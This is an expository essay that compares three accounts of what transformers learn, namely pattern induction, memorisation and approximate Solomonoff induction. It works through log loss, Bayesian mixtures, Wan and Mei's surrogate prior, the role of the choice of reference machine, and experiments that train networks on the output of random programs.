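# What sequence models learn: pattern induction, memorisation or approximation of algorithmic probability

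## What the three accounts claim and where their predictions differ

A sequence model is a computer program that reads a string of symbols and assigns a probability to each symbol that could come next. The symbols may be bits, letters, or the word fragments (tokens) that language models use. Most large sequence models today are transformers, a kind of neural network that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. After enough training, a transformer can continue strings that appear nowhere in its training data, and researchers disagree about how it does this. In one account, the transformer in effect weighs the programs that could have generated the string and favours the short ones. In another, it finds earlier stretches of the string that resemble the latest one and repeats what followed them. In the third, it uses sequences and tasks that it stored during training.

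One string will help to keep the accounts apart. The spaces are only there for legibility:

1 0 1 00 1 000 1 0000 1 00000 1 000000 1 000000

The sequence consists of runs of zeros separated by single ones, and each completed run is one zero longer than the previous run. The seventh run has six zeros so far. Anyone who has noticed this pattern expects one more zero and then a one.

### The transformer, its context and its weights

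A transformer turns each symbol into a vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Its characteristic operation is attention, which carries information from earlier symbols to the current position. At each position the network computes a query, a key and a value vector. It compares the query with the keys at the positions up to that point, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the values. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) gives the usual notation for this, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a query or key vector. After the last layer the network converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next symbol. Training adjusts the network's parameters, also called weights, so that the symbols that actually occur get higher probabilities.

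In-weights learning is what a model stores in its parameters during training. In-context learning is any use a model makes of its context to improve its predictions while its weights stay fixed. Many papers use the latter term only for inferring a task from a few worked examples, such as translating an English word into French after seeing other English words paired with their translations. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue for the wide sense in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*. Their spectrum runs from reproducing an item after a delay, through matching pronouns to nouns, to learning new tasks. The wide sense suits the present question because it includes both copying from the context and inferring a generating program, so it does not prejudge which of these a model does.

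The two kinds of learning can be compatible. If a transformer infers from the string above how the runs grow, it does so using a procedure that training put into its weights.

### Log loss as code length

Sequence models are trained on log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the symbol that occurred. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was 1/2, 2 bits if it was 1/4, and 10 bits if it was 1/1024. A model that is certain of the next symbol has zero loss if it is right and infinite loss if it is wrong.

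Log loss is measured here in bits, the same unit as file size. Arithmetic coding divides the interval from 0 to 1 in proportion to the model's predicted probabilities for the first symbol. It keeps the slice for the symbol that occurred, divides that slice according to the next predictions, and repeats this to the end of the string. The width w of the last slice equals the probability of the whole string, and a binary number that identifies the slice needs about log₂(1/w) digits. A recipient with the same model can repeat the steps to recover the string. The log loss summed over a sequence is therefore, to within a bit or two, the length of the code for that sequence under the model. Work on text compression such as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) still starts from this sum.

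Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) applied this equivalence in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained mostly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their raw size and recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 58.5% for PNG and 30.3% for FLAC, which are formats designed for images and audio. The model's weights did not change during the test, so much of the gain presumably came from in-context learning. These figures exclude the size of the model. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its raw size, but including the model at two bytes per parameter raised the total to 1,408.9%. Model size can be ignored when comparing predictions, but it matters when inferring from good compression that a model has found a short program, because the weights count towards the program's length.

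Regret is a predictor's log loss minus that of a stated reference predictor on the same data.

### Why log loss over many sources yields a Bayesian mixture

Training data rarely come from one source. Suppose that a source θ turns up with probability P(θ) and then emits a string x with probability P(x|θ). The model sees x and never θ, and gives the string a probability π(x). Its average loss is

Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_x P(x|θ) [−log π(x)] = −Σ_x P(x) log π(x), where P(x) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(x|θ).

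The right-hand side depends on the sources only through their weighted average P(x). A standard result of information theory says that such a sum is smallest when π equals P. So the best predictor is the average of the sources, each with its training frequency as its weight. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, give this derivation and then condition the average on the symbols already seen:

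P(next | past) = Σ_θ P(θ | past) P(next | θ, past).

This is a Bayesian mixture, in which each source's prediction is weighted by the source's prior and by how well it has predicted the string so far.

Suppose each training sequence comes from one of two coins, used equally often, which land on 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. A model that minimises log loss first gives 1 a probability of 0.5. After a single 1, the odds are nine to one that the coin favours 1, so the probability of another 1 rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After two 1s, it is 0.89. The model appears to be learning, although its function from context to prediction stays the same. Ortega and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 20 memory cells on strings of ten tosses and plotted its internal states in two dimensions. The states formed a lattice much like the one that running counts of heads and tails would form.

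The network's predictions depend on what the mixture contains. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) considers a network that trained on biased coins and then meets a fair one. Its loss rises at first, because every toss is evidence for a bias that the coin does not have. With the two coins above, the expected loss on a fair coin is 1 bit at the first toss and about 1.38 bits at the second.

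The derivation assumes a list of sources and their weights, which are what the three accounts disagree about. If the sources are all programs, with weights that halve with each extra bit of length, the mixture is Solomonoff's predictor, defined below. The sources could instead be Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the last k symbols, with transition probabilities drawn at random from a standard distribution. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) derives the optimal predictor for this case, which counts what followed earlier occurrences of the last k symbols and smooths the counts slightly. This predictor matches patterns and is also exactly Bayesian. If the sources are only the tasks that occurred in training, the mixture is a memorising predictor, whereas a generalising predictor averages over the whole distribution from which those tasks came. Evidence that a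 transformer "behaves like a Bayesian" therefore does little by itself to support any of the accounts.

Training also may not produce the optimal predictor. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) notes that the mixture is the unique best predictor in expectation, but that it is far from clear whether a given network can represent it or whether gradient descent will find it. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, call both assumptions unrealistic in the case they study, where the sources are random programs. Their version of the argument has a further problem because a real training set is finite, and log loss on a finite set is minimised by the empirical distribution, which is the list of training strings with their frequencies. A network with unlimited capacity and a perfect optimiser would therefore only recall its training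 data. When real networks generalise, the loss on the training set cannot be the whole explanation. Limited capacity, the path that gradient descent takes, or the variety of the data must also contribute.

### Algorithmic probability and a predictor that only counts

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts on a fixed universal machine, which is a machine that can run any program. A string of a thousand repetitions of 01 has low complexity because a program needs only a loop and a count to print it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves.

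Algorithmic probability replaces the single shortest program with all the programs that fit. Feed the machine random bits as its program. The chance that its output begins with x is

M(x) = Σ_p 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over programs p whose output begins with x.

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, and 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the chance that ℓ(p) coin flips spell out exactly p. To prevent double counting, Chedid states that p enters the sum only if no shorter beginning of p already makes the machine print x. Each additional bit halves a program's weight, so short programs supply most of the total. Solomonoff induction predicts by conditioning, so the weight of a 1 after x is M(x1)/M(x). Nobody can compute M(x) exactly, because a program that has not yet printed x may still do so, and no general method can tell which programs will. One can only approach M(x) from below by running more programs for longer.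 The method is appealing because Solomonoff proved that its total expected error is finite for any computable source, although the bound on that error depends on the chosen machine.

For the growing runs, one program in the sum lengthens the run by one each time. Another does the same until the run reaches six, then keeps it at six. Both print all 34 symbols but differ on the next one. The capped program needs extra instructions for the cap. If these take five bits, for illustration, the uncapped program carries 32 times the weight, and a mixture of just these two gives a probability of about 0.97 that the next symbol is 0. The capped program stays in the sum until a seventh zero rules it out.

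A much humbler predictor serves as the standard of comparison. The Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator adds one half to the count of each symbol, so that after a zeros and b ones it gives the next 1 a probability of

(b + ½) / (a + b + 1).

This too is a Bayesian mixture, over coins of every possible bias, with a prior (the Beta(½, ½) distribution) that puts somewhat more weight near the extremes. To use it on strings with structure, one keeps separate counts for each context, such as the last six symbols. In the growing runs, the last six symbols are all zeros. Six zeros in a row have occurred once before, at the end of the sixth run, and a 1 came next. The estimated probability of a 1 is therefore (1 + ½)/(1 + 1) = 0.75. That leaves a probability of 0.25 for a 0, so encoding the 0 when it comes takes 2 bits.

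Methods based on counting can also favour simplicity. Context tree weighting, which *Adaptive Context Tree Weighting* (2012) describes and extends, averages counting-based estimators over many ways of choosing the context and gives simpler choices more prior weight. It does this without using general-purpose programs, so a preference for simple explanations does not prove that a model approximates algorithmic probability.

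### The accounts as claims that could be false

Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, state the algorithmic account as a set of hypotheses. The main one is that transformers can be modelled as approximations of Solomonoff induction, and that they approximate it more closely than other sequence prediction methods do. A testable version is that a transformer's probabilities on a new string stay close to those of a mixture over programs in which each extra bit of program length halves the weight. If a predictor q has weight w in a mixture, the mixture gives every string at least w times the probability that q gives it. The mixture's regret against q, meaning the extra bits it needs to encode the string, is therefore at most log₂(1/w), however long the string. With a weight of 1/8, the limit is 3 bits. If a transformer's regret against some very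 simple predictor keeps growing with the length of the string, the transformer is not a mixture that gives that predictor any appreciable weight, which would count against the claim.

One objection to the account concerns the training objective. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that next-token training fits whatever conditional probabilities the data supply and has no program-weighted mixture in it. They allow that a network may still learn algorithmic regularities. Young and Witbrock themselves list weaker hypotheses, including that transformers are mixtures over simpler machines such as finite-state automata or Markov chains. But a mixture over Markov chains predicts by counting, so that version of the account is hard to distinguish from pattern matching.

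On the pattern-matching account, a model's predictions on new strings depend on what followed similar stretches earlier in the context. Induction heads are a known mechanism for this. They are attention circuits that find earlier occurrences of the current symbol and predict what came after them. The account fails wherever a model reliably predicts a continuation that no earlier match supports. The growing runs require such a continuation, because a 0 has never followed six zeros earlier in the string.

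If a model is recalling, its prediction on a test string should get worse when that string, its close relatives and its task are removed from the training set. If the prediction does not get worse, the model was not recalling. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (Lepage, Mary and Picard, 2025) reports a test of this kind, in which small transformers were trained on some Markov chains and tested on others. The networks estimated the transition probabilities from context above a certain model size and training-set size, and memorised training patterns below it. Recall therefore occurs in some conditions and not others, and the account is better read as a claim about how far it extends. The account is harder to refute for large language models, because their training text is enormous and seldom public.

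A single model could use different methods on different inputs. For example, a transformer could reproduce a famous sequence from memory, continue an unfamiliar one by copying from earlier in it, and continue a third by computing its rule.

### Where a preference for short programs could sit

The claim that transformers favour simple explanations can be about training or about how the trained model makes predictions. During training, many sets of weights would fit the data, and gradient descent might tend to settle on one that implements a simple function. After training, when several rules explain a context, the model might give more probability to what the simpler rule predicts. Young and Witbrock list these as separate hypotheses. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) argues that the usual form of Solomonoff induction describes only prediction at test time, because it continues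 a single sequence and has no natural way to learn from an unordered dataset. He proposes a prior over universal machines, which a dataset can update much as training updates a network, and proves that the resulting class of predictors is the same as Solomonoff's.

Either preference can exist without the other. A training process with a strong bias towards simplicity might well settle on the rule "find the last place where this happened and repeat what came next", because it is a very short program. The resulting model would predict a 1 after the sixth zero, without favouring short programs in context. Conversely, if the training strings come from random programs, as in the experiments of Grau-Moya and colleagues, short programs produce more of the data. A model that merely matches the data will then favour short programs in context, even if gradient descent has no bias towards simplicity.

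Many experiments measure either how a trained model uses its context or which networks gradient descent favours, but not both. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025), for instance, describes a transformer trained on a mixture of Markov chains, some with a memory of one symbol and some with a memory of three. Given a new string from a one-symbol chain, the model used one-symbol statistics, although three-symbol statistics could also have described the string. This result concerns the trained model's use of context, and it leaves open whether gradient descent favoured some possible networks over others.

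### The growing runs, predictor by predictor

A copier that follows the longest earlier match finds that the string's last twelve symbols have appeared before, followed by a 1. It therefore predicts 1, while the growth rule predicts 0. If the next symbol is 0, the growth rule then predicts 1, but the copier finds two equally long matches, one followed by 0 and the other by 1. The table shows what the main predictors output at both steps, assuming the copier breaks ties by using the latest match.

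| Predictor | Probability of 1 after six zeros | Cost when 0 comes | Probability of 1 after seven zeros | Cost when 1 comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rule | near 0 | near 0 bits | near 1 | near 0 bits |
| Longest-match copier | near 1 | many bits | near 0 | many bits |
| Krichevsky-Trofimov, last six symbols | 0.75 | 2 bits | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| Krichevsky-Trofimov, no context | 0.21 | 0.35 bits | 0.21 | 2.26 bits |

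The table has no row for a model that only recalls, because its prediction depends on what it stored. If its training data contained this string or others with growing runs, it may continue the string correctly. If the closest string it stored has runs that stop at six zeros, it will assign a high probability to a 1.

The estimator in the bottom row ignores order altogether. It correctly favours 0 after the sixth zero, but only because 27 of the 34 symbols are zeros. Its error shows up at the next step, so a test that scored only the symbol after the sixth zero as right or wrong would have put this estimator in the same class as the growth rule.

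Accuracy depends only on which symbol a model ranks highest, and on easy sequences almost every predictor ranks the same symbol highest. After 0101010101, for example, a short program and a copier both predict 0. A Krichevsky-Trofimov estimate conditioned on the last symbol gives 0 a probability of 0.9, and any model trained on much data has seen the pattern before. Even the growing runs are mostly easy. In the run of length n, the copier gets at least n − 1 of the n + 1 symbols right, counting the closing 1. That is 75% in the seventh run and 98% in the hundredth, so its accuracy approaches 100% although it never learns the rule.

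Ozelim and Zenil (2026) met the same difficulty in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, which uses a benchmark built from short programs on a tiny machine. Models answered up to 92% of the queries correctly, but 45 of the 46 configurations that exposed their probabilities were further from the exact Bayesian answer than a reference that presses keys at random. In the part of the benchmark that shows input-output examples, the examples left only one possible answer in 63% of cases. The distance measure gives every predictor a perfect score in those cases, even the worst possible one.

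Ortega and colleagues open their discussion of prediction by asking what follows the string 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, which is similar to the growing runs. The answer is 1, because each run of ones is one longer than the last. The copier also predicts 1, because the last five symbols have occurred before and a 1 followed them then. A plain count of ones and zeros gives the same answer. The copier and the rule differ one symbol later, when the copier predicts 0 and the rule predicts another 1.

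## The argument that next-token prediction approximates algorithmic probability

On the growing runs, a predictor that weights programs by their length predicts a seventh zero where the copier predicts a 1. One well-chosen string proves little, but a theorem also limits the errors of Solomonoff induction on every source a computer could simulate. Researchers who say language models approximate algorithmic probability hope that some of this guarantee applies to the models too.

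### Solomonoff's bound

Ray Solomonoff, who founded algorithmic information theory, put forward his universal prior in 1964. The theorem concerns a source μ that emits bits with probabilities some program can compute, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest such program. At each step, take the probability that Solomonoff's predictor M gives to a 0, subtract the true probability, and square the difference. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, give this limit on the expected total over an endless sequence:

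Σ_t E[(M(0 | x₁…x_t) − μ(0 | x₁…x_t))²] ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ) + c, where c is a constant.

The reason is the limit on regret that holds for any Bayesian mixture. M gives μ a weight of roughly 2^(−K(μ)), so it needs at most about K(μ) more bits to encode the sequence than a predictor that uses μ itself. A prediction that is off by d adds at least 2d²/ln 2 bits on average, so the limit on extra bits also limits the expected sum of squared errors. For a source with a 100-bit program, ignoring c, that sum is at most about 35. Even in an infinite sequence, the expected number of predictions that are off by 0.1 or more is then at most about 3,500.

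The theorem does not account for computation time. A short program that takes a century to print its next bit gets the same weight as one of equal length that takes a second, whereas a transformer passes every symbol through the same number of layers. The theorem also does not specify when the errors occur. If the shortest description of a source is ten million bits long, M may predict badly for more symbols than most documents contain. The limit on error is also an average over what the source might emit. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) note in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* that it gives no worst-case guarantee for a single sequence.

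The theorem's scope depends on how much of the world is computable. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) appeals to the Church-Turing thesis, on which a Turing machine can carry out any precisely described procedure, and concludes that computable sources include essentially every conceivable natural environment. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, calls such a stance about nature hard to evaluate and instead considers the methods people use to make predictions. These methods are plausibly computable, and a mixture over all computable predictors has at most a constant regret against each of them. But this mixture, like M, is not computable, so nobody could use it, and anyone who approximates M(x) never knows how close the approximation is.

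Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument shows that no computable predictor can replace the mixture. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by choosing at each step a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor then loses at least one bit on every symbol. But the sequence is computable, so another predictor gets every symbol right, and the first predictor's regret grows without limit.

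Every transformer has such a sequence, but for a large model it is an unusual one, because the program that prints it must contain the model or instructions for training it. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up about 1.1 trillion bits, and M's own regret on the sequence could be as large as the length of the program. Putnam's argument rules out the full guarantee for language models, but it doesn't settle how they compare with M on strings of ordinary length.

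### From a useful model to a rough approximation

Young and Witbrock treat Solomonoff induction mainly as a standard of comparison. They liken it to Claude Shannon's 1950 solution to computer chess, which evaluates the entire tree of possible games. No computer could carry out that solution, but it helps to explain practical chess programs, which search part of the tree and estimate the rest. Young and Witbrock similarly propose to describe a transformer by how it departs from Solomonoff induction.

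Young and Witbrock's positive evidence is indirect. They cite other researchers' proofs that neural networks, including transformers, can emulate any Turing machine. They also cite the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a randomly initialised network contains small subnetworks that would perform about as well as the whole network if trained alone. They suggest that a random network contains something close to every program, and that training gives more weight to the relevant ones, much as Solomonoff's updating does. This suggestion is closer to an analogy than to evidence. The emulation proofs show that a suitable setting of the weights exists, but gradient descent may never find it. Many of the proofs also require unlimited precision because they store the machine's memory in the digits of a single number, a problem Young and Witbrock raise themselves. They also cite experiments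 in which transformers generalised well on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory and worse on tasks that need more.

When discussing their networks trained on random programs, Grau-Moya and colleagues made a stronger suggestion in 2024, that in-context learning in large language models may roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. Genewein and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, have since argued this at length. Training with log loss on many sources leads to a Bayesian mixture of those sources. Solomonoff's theory allows almost any weighting of programs, provided that every program gets some weight. Text, code and mathematics written by people come from many different processes, so training on them should produce a mixture that leans heavily towards human concerns but is still approximately universal.

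The argument is weakest where it moves from a great variety of processes to nearly all programs. Genewein and colleagues concede that even vast collections of human data do not cover the outputs of every program, that real transformers are not universal, and that the gap to Solomonoff induction is still large.

They also split a model's loss into the entropy of the source, the extra loss from using M instead of the true source, and the gap between M and the network. The last part can be negative, however, when averaged over the true source. For example, a language model will predict the opening lines of an English letter better than M does on any small, plain machine, because M has not yet been given any English. A fair comparison would either condition M on the training data first or, as Wan and Mei do, run M on a machine with the same knowledge built in.

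### Wan and Mei's construction

Wan and Mei claim to prove that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's prior and that next-token prediction approximates Solomonoff induction. They argue this by turning a trained model into a family of programs.

Arithmetic coding with the model compresses a string x into a code e(x). The model, the number n(x) of decoding steps, the code e(x) and a random seed s together form a program. A universal machine that runs this program decodes x and then continues it by sampling from the model. The program counts towards M(x), as does any program whose output begins with x.

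The model does not change after training, so Wan and Mei next move it into the universal machine, where it no longer adds to the program's length. They write the other parts in a code that marks its own end, at a cost of about 2 log₂ n bits for a number n. Adding the weights of the programs for all possible seeds gives a surrogate prior:

M̄(x) = Σ_s 2^(−ℓ(x, s)), where ℓ(x, s) is the length of the program for x with seed s.

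All these programs also belong to the sum for M(x), so M̄(x) ≤ M(x). A lower log loss makes e(x) shorter and M̄(x) larger, which Wan and Mei interpret as an approach to M(x). To predict, they divide the surrogate for the lengthened string by the surrogate for x. If x has t symbols and P is the language model's probability, nearly everything else cancels:

M̄(next | x) ≈ t² / (4(t + 1)²) · P(next | x).

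The factor in front is the same for every possible next symbol, so rescaling the probabilities to sum to one cancels it and leaves the language model's own prediction.

The algebra recovers P because the construction began with P. The same construction works with a fair coin in place of the language model. The coin's code for x is as long as x, its programs also belong to the sum for M(x), and the division gives every symbol a probability of one half, but this does not show that tossing a coin approximates Solomonoff induction. The argument therefore needs the further premise that M̄ is close to M, which the inequality cannot establish because it also holds for the coin.

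This premise can hold only if the model is built into the machine. On an ordinary machine, a program that includes a 70-billion-parameter model is over a trillion bits long, while a program that contains x and an instruction to print it is barely longer than x. For any string of ordinary length, the programs built from the language model would therefore account for almost none of M(x).

M̄ may be far from M even on a machine that contains the model. Zenil and colleagues object that a rising lower bound need not converge on the quantity it bounds, because other programs may supply much of the total. Suppose that, after the growing runs, the language model's programs hold a quarter of the weight in M and assign a probability of 0.75 to a 1, while the programs holding the rest of the weight print a 0. The probability of a 1 is then about 0.19 under M and 0.75 under the surrogate.

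According to Zenil and colleagues, a later version of Wan and Mei's work explicitly assumes, in its result on prediction, that M̄(x) is approximately equal to M(x). If this holds for x and its continuations, the result follows almost immediately. The 2025 formula also gives a reason to doubt the assumption. The 4 in its denominator comes from counting two extra bits of code for every symbol, although arithmetic coding needs only about two for the whole string. Taken literally, this makes M̄ shrink fourfold with each symbol relative to what the same model with an ordinary arithmetic code would contribute to M. The rescaling removes this factor from the predictions, but M̄ would still be far below M on any long string.

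Wan and Mei also tested ways of choosing examples for a prompt. Based on their theory, they expected examples to help more when the model gives the correct label a low probability. With ten such examples, Qwen2.5 3B, a small language model, classified 90.1% of text messages correctly as spam or not, compared with 76.6% with high-confidence examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two accuracies were nearly the same, at 85.6% and 85.2%. The experiment does little to support the link with Solomonoff, because difficult examples tend to be informative on most theories of learning and there was no comparison with randomly chosen examples.

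### Compression as evidence

The best-known empirical support comes from Delétang and colleagues, who showed that Chinchilla can compress images and speech. Genewein and colleagues infer from this that the model has learned to detect and use general algorithmic patterns in its context.

As with Llama 2, including the parameters in the compressed size reverses the model's advantage over standard compressors. For a dataset of fixed size, a larger model reduces the total only up to a point, after which its extra parameters add more than they save. Leaving the parameters out is equivalent to making the model part of the universal machine.

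Genewein and colleagues also describe a follow-up by Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues (2025) that used much smaller transformers, with up to 20 million parameters. These could compress a gigabyte of data better than both general-purpose and specialised compressors, even when their parameters were counted in the compressed size, but only for kinds of data seen in training. A network trained on text and images did well on images from other collections but not on audio. So far, transfer to an unfamiliar medium has appeared only in models far too large to count as short programs for the data in these tests, and nobody has established at what size it begins.

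*Lossless data compression by large models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported compressed files roughly half the size of those produced by JPEG-XL for images and FLAC for audio. The study used models suited to each medium, so the result is stronger evidence that good predictions improve compression than that learning from text transfers to other media.

Good compression is also weak evidence of a program-length prior. Zenil and colleagues give the example of LZW, a compressor that shortens regular strings by building a dictionary of repeated substrings, without assigning weights to programs. Neighbouring pixels resemble one another and sound waves repeat, so a model that only matched patterns in its context could also compress images and speech considerably. A better test would use strings that ordinary compressors shrink equally well but that come from programs of different lengths.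 In an experiment by Zenil and colleagues, context tree weighting predicted the next bit much better than a transformer, but was no better at extrapolating or at recovering the exact mechanism that generated the data.

### Whether the data supply a preference for short programs

The objection of Zenil and colleagues that next-token training contains no weighting of programs rests on a short derivation. Let P(x) be the distribution of the raw data, and let w(x) be the weight that filtering, repetition or synthetic data give to each example. Training then aims at

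P_w(x) = w(x) P(x) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

If the model can represent any distribution, log loss is lowest when the model equals P_w, but the loss does not determine w. More computing power brings the model closer to P_w without changing P_w. On this view, whoever selects the data does part of the induction, and explanations of a model's success should attribute that part to data selection, not log loss.

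Genewein and colleagues can accept this whole derivation, since their argument starts from the same fact about log loss, but they locate the prior in the data. Training strings generated by random programs do contain such a prior, and Zenil and colleagues cite this case to illustrate their point. For synthetic data, the two sides disagree mostly about what to credit for the approximation.

For human text, they disagree on the empirical question of whether the processes behind the text become steeply rarer as their shortest descriptions get longer. Some simple patterns are certainly common, such as numbered lists and repeated table rows. But a standard software licence is also common in web data, and it has no very short description. A model that matches its data will give the licence a high probability after the first few words, whereas M on a plain machine would not. Genewein and colleagues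 list how a dataset's algorithmic diversity affects the learned prior as an open question.

A defender can also reply that the preference comes from the architecture or from gradient descent. This is compatible with the objection, which concerns only what the loss entails. Experiments are then needed to determine whether real networks acquire such a preference, because this can't be inferred from good log loss scores.

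### The choice of machine

Program length depends on the programming language. For two universal machines U and V,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

where c is the length of a program that lets U imitate V. The constant does not depend on x, so it matters little for very long strings. For short strings it can decide the prediction. In the earlier illustration with the growing runs, five extra bits for the capped program gave a seventh zero a probability of 0.97. Now take a machine whose basic loop stops at six unless the program tells it otherwise. The growing program is then the one that needs five more bits, and the probability of a seventh zero drops to 0.03. Both machines are universal.

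*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) discusses the usual reply that the difference disappears as data accumulate. If the seventh zero comes, it rules out the capped program on both machines, and they agree from then on. More generally, for any two universal machines, each machine's prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other's prior gives it. A standard theorem then implies that, with probability one, their predictions converge.

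Defenders answer the separate complaint that M is incomputable by pointing to approximations, such as a search for short programs that stops after a fixed time. Neth argues that this answer is incompatible with the appeal to convergence. Putnam's construction shows that every computable probability measure gives zero probability to some computable infinite sequence. Two approximations may give zero probability to different sequences, so they are not guaranteed to converge. A result of Nielsen and Stewart implies that one approximation may have to give some probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence.

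If a transformer approximates Solomonoff induction at all, it does so in this computable way. Given Neth's argument, we cannot assume that an arbitrary choice of machine, or its counterpart in a network's architecture and training data, will stop mattering once the context is long enough. The argument does not show that two transformers' predictions will diverge.

The looser claim that some universal machine favours a given model's predictions is also nearly empty, because a machine can be chosen to make it true of any computable predictor. For example, a universal machine can have the longest-match copier built in, softened slightly so that it never gives a symbol zero probability, and run it when given a three-bit instruction. The prior of that machine gives the copier a weight of 1/8 and has a regret of at most 3 bits against it on any string. The same construction works for a coin, a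 Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator or a language model.

Young and Witbrock suggest a better use of this freedom. They propose studying how closely training resembles choosing a machine that has short codes for patterns in the training corpus. The model's knowledge of English would then be part of the machine, and the prompt would be the sequence to predict. This makes the comparison with M fairer, but the claim must then be about what the model does as its context grows.

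Zenil and colleagues accept that the choice of reference machine matters, but argue that using a compressor or a neural network doesn't avoid it. Each has a computational language that nobody has written down and that may not be universal. If the machine is explicit, researchers can at least replace it and see how the results change. Zenil and colleagues report that earlier work found complexity rankings broadly stable across several natural choices of machine. To make a claim falsifiable, researchers would need to name the machine or the class of programs in advance and state how much regret they allow, as Zenil and colleagues do when they measure 26 language-model checkpoints. Experiments that train networks on the output of a known machine already meet the first condition.

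## Transformers trained on the output of random programs

Nobody knows which processes produced the text that language models train on, so any claim about the prior they learn from it is partly guesswork. Grau-Moya and colleagues avoided this problem by generating their own training data. They ran random programs on a small universal machine and trained transformers and other networks to predict the programs' output.

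### Sampling the programs

The machine runs BrainPhoque, a variant of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. It has a row of 200 memory cells, each holding a number from 0 to 16, and a pointer to one of them. The language has seven instructions. Two move the pointer left or right, and two add or subtract one in the current cell, with 16 wrapping round to 0. Two more open and close a loop that repeats until the current cell holds 0, and the last prints the number in the current cell.

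For example, the program "add one, open a loop, print, close the loop" prints 1 forever. If every instruction is equally likely, a random program begins this way with probability (1/7)⁴, or 1 in 2,401. With another "add one" after "print", the program counts from 1 to 16 and then leaves the loop, but the probability falls to 1 in 16,807. Each instruction adds log₂ 7 (about 2.8) bits to a program's length, so short programs dominate the data by construction.

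The sampler draws a new instruction only when the run reaches the end of the program written so far, so it spends no time on code that never runs. A run stops after 1,000 steps or 256 printed symbols. Without the step limit, a program that loops forever without printing would stall the sampler. The networks trained on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences in total.

Only about 0.02% of random programs printed anything other than a regular pattern. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore built a second sampler, which chooses each instruction based on the previous two and was trained on programs with interesting output. It raised the share of interesting sequences to 2.5%. The networks evaluated in the January 2024 version of the paper had not yet been trained on data from this sampler.

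### Why the predictor should converge

Let M′(x) be a truncated version of M(x) that counts only programs up to a certain length, stops each one after a fixed number of steps, and ignores output beyond a fixed length. M′ is computable, and running random programs within these limits produces samples from it. As the sample grows, the share of outputs that begin with x approaches M′(x).

A network that minimises log loss on the sample reproduces these shares. With unlimited data, its probability for a 0 after x approaches M′(x0) divided by the sum of M′ over all continuations of x by one symbol. This rescaling is needed because some programs print nothing after x, which makes the sum less than M′(x). Grau-Moya and colleagues handle this by counting the loss only up to the last symbol that a program printed. If the limits on program length, running time and output length then grow, M′ approaches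 M, and the predictor approaches a rescaled version of Solomonoff's.

This argument rests on the same unrealistic assumptions about capacity and training as before. The experiments also used fixed limits, so a program that first prints at step 1,001 contributed nothing. The largest transformer had six layers, far too few to carry out 1,000 steps of a program one after another. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that transformers can sometimes compress many steps of a computation into a few layers. A network that predicts well here must therefore have learned such shortcuts or be doing something other than running programs.

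A theorem in the paper shows that, under mild conditions, the mixture is still universal when the sampler that favours interesting programs replaces the uniform one, even though the weights no longer depend only on length. The sampler must be computable, it must give every finite program some probability, and the probability of any particular program must shrink to zero as more instructions are specified. The proof uses an arithmetic decoder to turn fair coin flips into programs with exactly the sampler's probabilities. Combining this decoder with the original machine gives a new machine that, when fed fair coin flips, prints each string with the same probability as the original machine does with the new sampler. The new machine is also universal, so its mixture is an ordinary Solomonoff prior.

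The sampler's probabilities for the two one-bit extensions of a program beginning must also sum to its probability for that beginning. If a beginning of ℓ bits instead gets a weight of 4^(−ℓ), half the weight is lost with each further bit. On a sequence of fair coin tosses, the resulting predictor infinitely often gives the symbol that occurs next a probability below 1/3, when this probability should settle at 1/2.

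Under the theorem, changing the sampler thus amounts to changing the machine. The choice can still matter a great deal for short strings, as it did for the growing runs.

### Context tree weighting as an exact reference

M cannot be computed, so Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on variable-order Markov sources, for which the best possible predictor is known exactly. In these sources, the probability of the next bit depends on the last few bits, but the number of bits that matter varies. A source might use one probability after a 0, another after 01 and a third after 11. These contexts form the leaves of a binary tree. They sampled each tree by starting with a single leaf and tossing a fair coin for each leaf to decide whether to keep it or split it in two, down to a maximum depth of 24. Each final leaf gets its own bias, drawn from the Beta(½, ½) distribution used in the Krichevsky-Trofimov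 estimator.

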